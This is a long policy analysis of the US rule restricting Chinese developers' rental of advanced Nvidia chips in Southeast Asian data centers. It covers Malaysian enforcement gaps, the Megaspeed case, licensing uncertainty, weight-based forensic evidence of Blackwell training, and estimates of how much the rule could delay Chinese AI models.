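Nvidia has mixed incentives to screen buyers strictly. It earns money from every chip a cloud operator buys, no matter who rents it. But while demand exceeds supply, refusing a doubtful buyer costs it little because it can sell the chip to someone else. Its checks also have a poor record. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If that is right, Nvidia counted a connection to a large Chinese company in Megaspeed's favor. Nvidia has since set up a committee to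 oversee export compliance.

The smaller list of authorized buyers also encouraged more Chinese groups to lease chips instead of buying or smuggling them, according to Tom's Hardware. Restrictions on renting could push some of that demand back to buying or smuggling. B300 hardware that sells for about $600,000 internationally reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, which leaves smugglers a lot of money to cover bribes, middlemen and lost shipments.

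### What Malaysia knows about its data centers

Malaysia could do more than any other country to help enforce the rule, but it has little information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of the importers.

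Malaysia's rules leave a gap. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips, but they still don't need a license to import them. Customs officers are therefore supposed to notice when chips leave, even though they have no complete record of which chips arrived. Data centers have never had to tell the government who their final users are.

Johari announced on 12 November that Malaysia would require data centers to disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and GPU imports. The ministry later said that only GPUs under US export controls would count, and that it would also collect customer information. These disclosures could reveal a company that imported 5,000 chips but has only 2,000 in its building, or a data center with far more Chinese customers than its suppliers know about.

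One limit of the plan is that electricity use is a poor guide to the number of chips, because servers draw different amounts of power and are not always busy. The Vanguard USA reports that Tom's Hardware pointed out another: Johari did not mention serial numbers, chip models or inspections. Without them, officials might be able to count the servers in a building but not tell whether they are the ones originally delivered.

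Timing is also a problem because the Malaysian government expects to introduce its data center bill in parliament in 2027, while existing providers need US licenses by 17 February. Malaysia can ask operators for information before then, but in late November the ministry still had no details of their Chinese customers. It was also waiting for Washington to clarify the US rule before sending operators an official notice about it.

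The United States will soon have much of the information that Malaysia wants. BIS should learn from the new licenses and monthly reports who is importing nearly every new chip that arrives lawfully. If BIS shared the names, Malaysian officials could inspect the buildings. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

Cooperation has been difficult so far. Singapore said on 12 November that it had received limited information or assistance from the United States in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. On 10 November, Johari said Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, partly because no foreign authority had formally asked it to.

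Johari also doubted that the subsidiary had broken any Malaysian law, saying that if a company buys GPUs for its own data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" against it (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). This is a serious problem for the rental rule, because Malaysia prohibits moving chips out of the country without a permit but not renting them to a Chinese company. Malaysia has a strong commercial interest in those tenants, so its willingness to act may depend on whether BIS carries out its threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion.

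### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best public example of how hard it can be to establish who a cloud company works for. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up the business in Singapore in 2023. Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year. The total eventually reached at least $7.5 billion, according to ChinaTalk.

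Two suspicions about Megaspeed often appear together: that it shipped some of its chips to China, and that it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and let Chinese companies use them. Shipping them to China would be smuggling, and to prove it investigators would need to find chips missing from data centers or present in China. Letting Chinese companies use them in Southeast Asia may have been lawful before November 2026, depending on the result of the dispute over BIS's 2023 rule.

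Alibaba's role seems to belong mainly to the second. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to reserve computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told CNA. In return, Apex got a claim on some of their assets. The same person said data center customers commonly make such prepayments, which is consistent with reports that Oracle and European neoclouds wanted deposits.

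At the price of Datasection's Osaka contract, about $27,000 per B200 per year, the $4.2 billion reservation would cover about 31,000 B200s for five years. The actual number of chips, their types, and how Apex divided the money among its suppliers are not public.

The connection between the companies was not especially well hidden. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* describes corporate records in which Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex under an agreement dated 18 June 2024. Apex's ultimate parent is Alibaba Group, and its registered address is in a building where Alibaba leases space. A supplier could have found the link to Alibaba by asking Speedmatrix for its secured creditors and looking up who owned them, but it would not have learned how many chips Alibaba used.

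The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed Huang, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The two departments confirmed this publicly on 16 November 2026, a week before BIS listed the companies. They have not disclosed any charges.

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. It says it has cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It has not published how many chips it owns or what the inspectors looked at. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error, says Apex never diverted restricted chips, and plans to challenge the decision. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no sign that Megaspeed's chips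 had left the country, though his government was still checking.

If all of Megaspeed's chips are in their racks, the suspicion of smuggling will look weak, but counting them won't show who used them. BIS now needs to know who used the chips at every operator that may have Chinese tenants. An investigation into Megaspeed that began in 2024 has not yet produced a public answer.

A host country can use its own criminal law against suspicious server purchases, as a case in Singapore shows. Prosecutors there have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese citizen, over 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025. The wider case involves five people and six companies. The latest charges, however, came about 21 months after the last purchase.

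Intermediaries can also be major suppliers. According to ChinaTalk, a New York Times investigation found that Aivres, the server maker that supplied INF Tech's chips, had sent more than $5 billion worth of American technology to data centers. An American company can be a lawful supplier even if its parent's shareholders include a Chinese server maker, so BIS can't judge a sale just by checking the supplier's name against a list. It has to look at who will use the servers in each sale.

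### ByteDance and the recommender exclusion

The exclusion for recommender systems could weaken the rule even if no one hides their identity. ByteDance is probably the customer that accounts for 69% of revenue at DayOne, an operator in Johor. It needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, so some of its capacity there probably qualifies for the exclusion.

The 69% is a share of DayOne's revenue, so it doesn't show how many AI chips the customer uses or for what purpose. Some of the money may pay for ordinary servers that store and deliver videos. Still, if BIS accepted broad claims about recommender systems, much of the largest known concentration of Chinese compute abroad could escape the license requirement. Chris McGuire, an export control analyst, said on ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading could create a very large loophole.

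A claim about what a customer uses its chips for is difficult to check from outside. The operator of a dedicated cluster can see how many chips the customer has and how much electricity they use, but it usually can't see the customer's code. The same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, so a report that was accurate when the supplier filed it may soon be out of date.

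BIS could reduce the problem by requiring regular audits, or by asking customers to run recommender systems on separate clusters and keep records of the jobs run there. It can also question non-American operators when they apply to bring new chips into Malaysia, since they need a license whatever the chips are for. That won't help with chips already there or with American operators such as Oracle.

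### Slow licensing and unknown criteria

BIS expects only about a hundred extra applications a year, but each may require officials to trace the ownership of several foreign companies, assess the operator's honesty and decide whether a Chinese tenant's use is acceptable. BIS was already slow, according to ChinaTalk, and many of the new applications will arrive together because existing providers share a deadline.

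Licensing delays would hurt Chinese developers at first, because an operator without a license can't lawfully add chips for them. Delays could also weaken the rule. If dozens of operators are still waiting for licenses on 17 February 2027, BIS may not want to punish them for its own slowness. An informal extension would be reasonable, but it might also benefit operators that never applied.

BIS's decisions will matter even more than how fast it makes them. In ChinaTalk's model of the rule's effects, the rule's reach depends on how much rented compute it covers, how much of that BIS approves, and how much escapes the rule anyway. The rule's reach is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half of the variation in its results.

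Lenient licensing could weaken the rule more than a large rise in evasion would. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves 20% of that, and developers obtain 10% of the rest through intermediaries. The rule then stops about 68% of rented compute (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). If evasion triples to 30%, the rule still stops 53%. If approvals triple to 60% instead, it stops only 34%.

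BIS has published no criteria for approval, so it could approve inference and refuse training, allow older Hopper chips but not Blackwell ones, or accept tenants that agree to audits. It could also use approvals as a concession in trade talks with Beijing. An operator therefore has no way to estimate its chances when deciding whether to spend months on an application and admit to having a Chinese tenant.

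### Will the administration want to enforce it?

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule, but the Commerce Department has to carry it out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly on 13 November that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Commerce did so ten days later, which suggests that it responds to pressure, although the press coverage of Jensen Huang probably mattered as much as Bessent's remarks.

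Doubts about Commerce also involve its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The New York Times alleged that Lutnick tried to weaken restrictions on selling AI chips to China, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. It also reported on A201, a data center due to open in Malaysia in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best servers. A201 is expected to provide compute to a large Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now lead. That relationship is not evidence that Lutnick helped the operator.

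The departments give a very different account. They credit Lutnick with the Megaspeed investigation and say that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six cases with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. But a government that prosecutes smugglers won't necessarily act against a Malaysian company that rents out chips openly, particularly if Nvidia wants to keep it as a customer.

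Nvidia's influence is the other reason to doubt enforcement. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain because, it writes, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang a week after BIS released the rule. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed.

Congress may make it harder for the Commerce Department to do nothing. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both said the department still had to explain why the listing took so long. Even an operator with friends in the administration therefore can't safely assume that the department will ignore a large Chinese tenant.

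### How to tell in 2027

The earliest evidence will come from what operators do after the deadline of 17 February 2027. If BIS is enforcing the rule, some should announce licenses, end contracts with Chinese customers or lose access to chips within a few months. Datasection is worth watching because it publishes its large orders. Its Osaka contract is worth $135.3 million a year, so investors would expect it to disclose a cancellation, and it would have good reason to announce a license.

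DayOne's accounts will be harder to interpret. If its largest customer's share of revenue falls well below 69%, the rule may be working, or DayOne may have found more customers. If the share stays the same, the customer may have a license, qualify for the recommender exclusion or be ignoring the rule.

Construction in Johor is a poor guide to enforcement for a similar reason. The sites could keep adding 70,000 H100-equivalents a month even under strict enforcement if American companies moved in. Knowing who the tenants are would be much more useful than counting buildings, and Malaysia's proposed disclosure law could help identify the tenants if parliament passes it and the government publishes some of the results.

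Prices in China may be an earlier sign of whether the restriction is being enforced. Developers that lose their rented chips will look for others, so strict enforcement should raise what they pay for smuggled B300s and any overseas capacity still available. A growing supply of Chinese chips would push those prices down.

Licensing figures would be better evidence than any of these, provided they show how much computing power BIS approves for Chinese tenants and not just how many applications it approves or refuses. One approval for 36,000 chips would matter more than ten refusals of small clusters. Congress could publish the amount even if BIS does not.

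The clearest sign of enforcement would be a penalty for renting alone. The public cases so far mostly concern suspected chip diversion. If BIS cut off an operator whose chips were all in place, and whose only offense was having an unlicensed Chinese tenant, other operators would know that BIS was willing to enforce the rule. By contrast, A201's suppliers will almost certainly need a license if it opens with the tenant the New York Times described, and opening without one would be hard to reconcile with serious enforcement.

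## How much do Chinese models depend on rented chips, and what would losing them cost?

Chinese developers depend on rented chips mainly for training, while much of their inference can run on chips inside China. They seem to have begun training several of their best 2026 models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. ChinaTalk's model of the November rule implies that BIS would have to stop a little over half of China's rented compute to delay the growth of China's large clusters by six months. Chinese models would probably fall behind by less than that, though Moonshot, which relies heavily on foreign data centers, expects much longer gaps between its releases.

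### Training from 4,500 kilometers away

The communication delay between Beijing and Johor makes no difference to a computing job that lasts two months. Chips that share a calculation need each other's results within microseconds, but they are all in the same building in Johor. Only the engineer's commands and the progress reports have to travel the roughly 4,500 kilometers between the two places. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message and its reply need at least 45 milliseconds, and perhaps 100 on real cables, which take longer routes.

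Moving data takes longer, but a developer has to do it only a few times. A finished model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it to China in about seven hours. Training data can be larger. Four engineers flew 80 terabytes of it to Malaysia in suitcases. Sending that much over the same connection would have taken a week, or two and a half months at a tenth of the speed.

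ChinaTalk claimed in April that latency rules out large-scale training abroad. When a reader disputed this, its author maintained that latency was a real issue but agreed that Chinese law on exporting user data was another big barrier. The latency claim would be right about a single run split between Johor and Beijing, since chips in the two places would have to wait for each other. A developer therefore can't easily add rented chips to its domestic ones for one large run, so the rented cluster has to be big enough to handle the run by itself.

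Chinese data rules probably limit which data a developer can train on abroad more than they limit training abroad itself. Public web pages and code are available from anywhere, but records of how people in China use a chatbot are user data. A developer could train the base model in Malaysia and do any later training on those records in China.

The best evidence that Chinese laboratories can train models on distant chips is that they already do so. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at China's main AI conference in Shanghai in July. They conclude that the laboratories still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware, accessed through offshore partners, to train the most advanced models.

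### Blackwell traces in six published models

The most specific official claim about a particular developer came in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand. According to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Kratsios cited US intelligence sources, so outsiders could not check the claim.

In November, an analysis of Moonshot's published files gave it some independent support. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit group Unemployment Labs, found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese developers. All six are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights.

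Before training starts, software fills a new model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A GPU divides this work among many parallel workers, called threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. The same sequence is therefore arranged differently on a different type of chip. In a simplified example from Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 threads fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

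Training then changes nearly all of the numbers, but a few stay the same. A language model has a row of weights for each word or symbol it can handle, and if a symbol never appears in the training data, its row can keep its starting values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that reproduced the unchanged values. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, while the B200 and B300 have 148. The GB200 and GB300, which pair Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia general-purpose processor, have 152 per GPU.

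| Developer | Model | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 |

DePue also tested the method on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the work. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested from Kimi K3. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* adds that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models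 whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The only other explanation DePue found is an AMD chip, the MI300X, with about half of its 304 units switched off. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using 377 surviving values for which Nvidia and AMD chips would give different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but it seems unlikely that four companies would have disabled about half the units in their AMD chips in just the right way.

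The identification of the chips therefore looks reliable, at least for the models DePue could test on hardware. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, though no outside group had repeated all of the hardware tests by mid-November.

### From a Blackwell trace to a rented chip

The trace identifies the chip that produced a model's starting values, but it doesn't prove that the same kind of chip trained the model, because a developer could create those values on one machine and train on another. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the report says the finding "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips did the training. Still, a developer would have little reason to prepare a model on Blackwell chips and then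 move to slower ones. The six models also represent at most five full training runs, because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3.

The trace also can't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. There is reason to suspect that DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in other countries. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the report says that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asia, and that dealers then dismantled the servers and moved them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such phantom data centers. The smugglers reportedly relied on eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. That fits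 DeepSeek-V4-Flash better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mostly in racks of 72. This is only a hint that V4-Pro's chips may have been abroad.

The evidence of renting is stronger for Moonshot, because three different kinds of evidence agree. Its Kimi K3 has the trace of a GB200 or GB300, the family of chips that Kratsios said Moonshot was using in Thailand. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who said the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

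The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun have Hopper traces instead, according to Soha. Those companies may still have used rented chips. The H800, H100 and H200 leave the same trace, so the method can't distinguish an H800 bought legally for a data center in Shanghai from an H100 rented in Malaysia. It also doesn't work on models whose developers keep the weights private. Outsiders often have no other evidence of which chips a developer used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform.

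### How few chips the final runs needed

DePue estimates that the five runs together used about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 2.5 H100e each, 12,000 chips equal about 30,000 H100e, or 3% of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

DePue is not confident in these counts, which assume, among other things, that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 chips, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. Even if the total were five times too low, the final runs would have used only about 15% of the rented compute.

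Developers use the rest for experiments, abandoned runs, smaller models and serving customers. A company that lost most of its rented chips could therefore probably still protect one big training run. It would have to test fewer ideas beforehand and serve fewer users afterward, and it would have trouble making its next model much larger than the last.

The same estimates can be used to gauge BIS's limit, which lets Chinese customers use 333 B200s at a data center without triggering the license requirement. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 1,500 chips six weeks or 1,000 chips eight weeks, the run used 8,000 to 9,000 chip-weeks and would take about six months on 333 B200s. Kimi K3 needed thousands of chips for two to three months, according to Financial Express. If it used 4,500, the same work would take between two and three and a half years on 333 B200s. A company trying to keep up with the best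 models could not work within the limit, though a small developer perhaps could.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay

ChinaTalk's model measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts installed capacity in China and abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

ChinaTalk's main result is that each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk doesn't give a more exact figure, but if that means 1.1 to 1.2 months, a six-month delay requires stopping 50% to 55% of the rented compute.

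| Share of rented compute stopped | Delay by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2–2.4 months |
| 34% | 3.7–4.1 months |
| 50% | 5.5–6.0 months |
| 68% | 7.5–8.2 months |
| 100% | 11–12 months |

The rows for 34% and 68% assume, hypothetically, that BIS approves 60% or 20% of the rentals under the rule, respectively, and that a tenth of the remainder escapes it. Licensing decisions alone could therefore roughly double or halve the delay. The table assumes that the delay rises in a straight line with the size of the cut, which is only approximately right. When compute is growing by a steady percentage, each further cut of the same size should add slightly more delay than the one before, because it removes a larger share of what is left.

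The Institute for Progress's October forecast provides a rough check. It put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. Without the rented chips or any replacements, the total at the end of 2027 would be 6 million. If the 4.6 million figure is for the end of 2026, China would have passed 6 million in about May 2027 with rented chips, so losing them would mean a delay of seven or eight months. That delay is shorter than the 11 or 12 months that ChinaTalk's figure implies for a complete cutoff, but the forecast covers one year less and includes small clusters, where rented chips matter less.

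If Chinese companies kept the 1 million H100e they already rent but couldn't add any more, the total in the same forecast would be 7 million H100e at the end of 2027, and the delay would be four or five months. BIS's legal position is strongest on new shipments, so the rule could have more than half of its possible effect by the end of 2027 even if every current tenant stayed.

### Why models would fall behind by less

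A company with fewer chips does not necessarily end up with a proportionally worse model. According to ServerNews' summary of the Institute for Progress's findings, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about 6.5 months. If China's compute doubled every year, it would take four years to grow 16-fold, so Chinese developers have evidently kept the gap in models much smaller than the gap in chips.

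ChinaTalk gives several reasons. A company that follows others can skip the experiments that failed and copy the methods that worked. It can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and it could steal a finished model's weights.

If the delay scales in proportion, six months of lost compute would mean less than one month of lost capability (6 ÷ 48 × 6.5 ≈ 0.8). That is probably an underestimate, because distillation, one of the shortcuts, is also becoming harder. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation more difficult. The Business Times reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that these safeguards have slowed Moonshot and that the company has begun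 distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

A distilled or stolen model still needs chips to run on, which matters more to companies with many users abroad. Graylin, writing in the report on the Shanghai conference, says text-based AI services earn little inside China and foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. A six-month delay in compute would therefore probably set Chinese developers' capabilities back by more than a few weeks but less than six months, and the evidence does not support a narrower range.

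### What the companies say

Tencent was the first large company to describe the damage. On 18 November 2026, the day before the rule took effect, its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Lau expected the next version of the company's Hunyuan model to take longer to train. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the call, adds that Lau said Tencent could no longer offer high-end GPUs abroad itself but might work with partners in different regions.

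Tencent was much less worried about its cloud business. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no substantial loss of cloud revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. He said that the business mainly runs inference, and that Tencent's more efficient models need only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. This fits Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and usually largest stage of training.

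Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its planned data centers abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. It did not say that any model would be late.

Moonshot expects to suffer the most. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally follow around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that K4 might not come out until about mid-2027. The person also said that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if Moonshot lost its overseas compute entirely, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

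Moonshot has already given up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data center, according to The Information. At the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, that money would have rented about 5,500 B200s for a year, more than the 4,500 chips DePue estimates for Kimi K3.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already delayed before the rule. Z.ai had planned to release it in November but missed that date, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and then hoped to finish by the end of the year. A person familiar with the matter said the rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

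All these companies have reasons to slant their accounts. A lab whose model is late would rather blame US export controls than its own engineers, and complaints about a chip shortage may help persuade Beijing to allow more Nvidia imports. Tencent also had a reason to play down the damage, because its shares had fallen the day before the call. Its admission that training would slow went against that interest, so it is more credible than the reassurance about cloud revenue.

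The statements are also forecasts. Existing providers have until February 2027 to get licenses, and as of early December none of these companies had publicly reported losing a cluster it was using. Moonshot's estimate of 12 months is for a complete cutoff, the worst case.

### Moving the money to Chinese chips

The companies have started to change their budgets, which is better evidence than their statements because a bad decision would cost them money. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a December Reuters report in The Straits Times, says all three are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, is considering moving as much as half.

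Much of the money would go to chips the companies design themselves or buy from Chinese suppliers. Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, though Huawei will probably remain its largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. None of them has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

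A rough calculation suggests that price is not the main problem. If Tencent spent half of the 30 billion yuan on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems at about $8 million each, it would get about 280 systems containing roughly 108,000 chips, with a combined peak speed equal to about 83,000 H100s. At the $70,000 per chip that DePue's report uses, the same money would buy about 32,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. But if Huawei's chips are no better than the H20 for training, as ChinaTalk has argued, the Huawei systems would equal only about 16,000 H100s for that purpose.

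Tencent may also struggle to find that many chips. Its 108,000 would be about 7% of the 1.6 million AI chips that Huawei expects to make in 2026, and Alibaba's overseas budget for Nvidia hardware is larger than Tencent's. SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output. Manufacturing abroad has become harder because TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is generally steering them toward much older processes. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to increasing Chinese production. It estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships.

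Some of the money may not go to chips. Three sources told Reuters that they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent's spending to fall in 2027. But Tencent had said two weeks earlier that its capital spending would stay near its current peak through 2027, according to HK01. Its plans may have changed, or the source may be wrong.

### Can Chinese chips train the best models?

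Chinese chips have a poor but improving record in training AI models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese developers trained more than 90% of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. In 2025, at the urging of Chinese authorities, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*.

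A few Chinese developers have now trained models without foreign chips. Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on domestic chips in early 2026. According to Soha, the delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips it developed itself. These examples show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it is quick or cheap. People who work with Huawei's chips told Graylin and colleagues that the chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that adapting models to them took up a lot of engineers' time.

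Huawei's approach is to connect more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it presented in Shanghai, can link up to 8,192. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train large models, though much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer. Tencent may therefore have enough domestic chips for inference, as it says, but still have to pay more per answer.

Better Chinese chips are also coming sooner than analysts expected. The Institute for Progress had expected Huawei to match the H200 in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. In September 2026 Huawei said its Ascend 960DT training chip would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. If this is the chip the Institute for Progress had in mind, Huawei will match the H200 less than a year after the rental rule took effect. It would still have to make the chip in large numbers despite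 the same shortages of memory and factory capacity.

### H200s and more efficient models

The largest ready substitute for rented chips may be the roughly 600,000 licensed American H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these chips could replace about half of the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated that developers could build competitive supercomputers from Hopper chips such as the H200, though for training these would cost about 50% more than Blackwell ones. Nvidia has stopped shipping more H200s, and the US licenses may require many of the existing ones to stay outside the mainland. But if Beijing admitted even a third of them, they would offset a good part of the compute that the rental rule might take away in its first year.

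Developers can also try to reduce the compute they need. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which came out in late November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. Training a model of its size takes between a quarter and three-eighths as much computation as training those larger models, if all are trained on the same data and use the same share of their parameters at a time.

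Gains of that size would more than offset the loss of rented chips in absolute terms. Rented chips supply about a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, so a developer with an average share would need to become about 50% more efficient to make up for losing all of it. But finding such improvements takes many experiments, and a company short of chips probably cuts experiments first. American developers can also adopt the methods that Chinese laboratories publish and apply them to far more compute.

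## Is closing the channel worth the cost?

If the United States wants to keep Blackwell chips from Chinese developers, it probably has to restrict rentals as well as sales, because a sales ban does little against a company that can rent the same chips in Johor. The downside depends mostly on how China responds. As of 5 December 2026, Beijing had threatened countermeasures but had not announced any against the rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had all chosen to talk to Washington, though the rule was already delaying chips and loans for their data centers.

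### Banning the sale but allowing the rental

Supporters of the restriction point out that the controls were inconsistent, since a Chinese company could not buy a B200 but could rent thousands of them and keep whatever it trained. Mike Lawler, who sponsored RASA, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, according to Tan. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Feith (2026) argued in testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, that the chip stays outside China while most of the strategic benefit goes there.

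Opponents of closing the channel can reply that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an Institute for Security and Technology memo (Tang and Tran, 2026), notes that cloud providers could cut a customer off at any time.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's future use, but it can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied to China. It also has little reason to cut off a paying customer unless a government or supplier forces it to. The ability to cut off access is therefore a better argument for allowing rentals under conditions than for leaving them unregulated.

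Tang and Tran describe one such arrangement, a "tiered cloud" with strict checks for Blackwell-class chips and easier access to weaker ones. The November rule sets one computing-power limit for both generations, though BIS could treat them differently when it decides on licenses.

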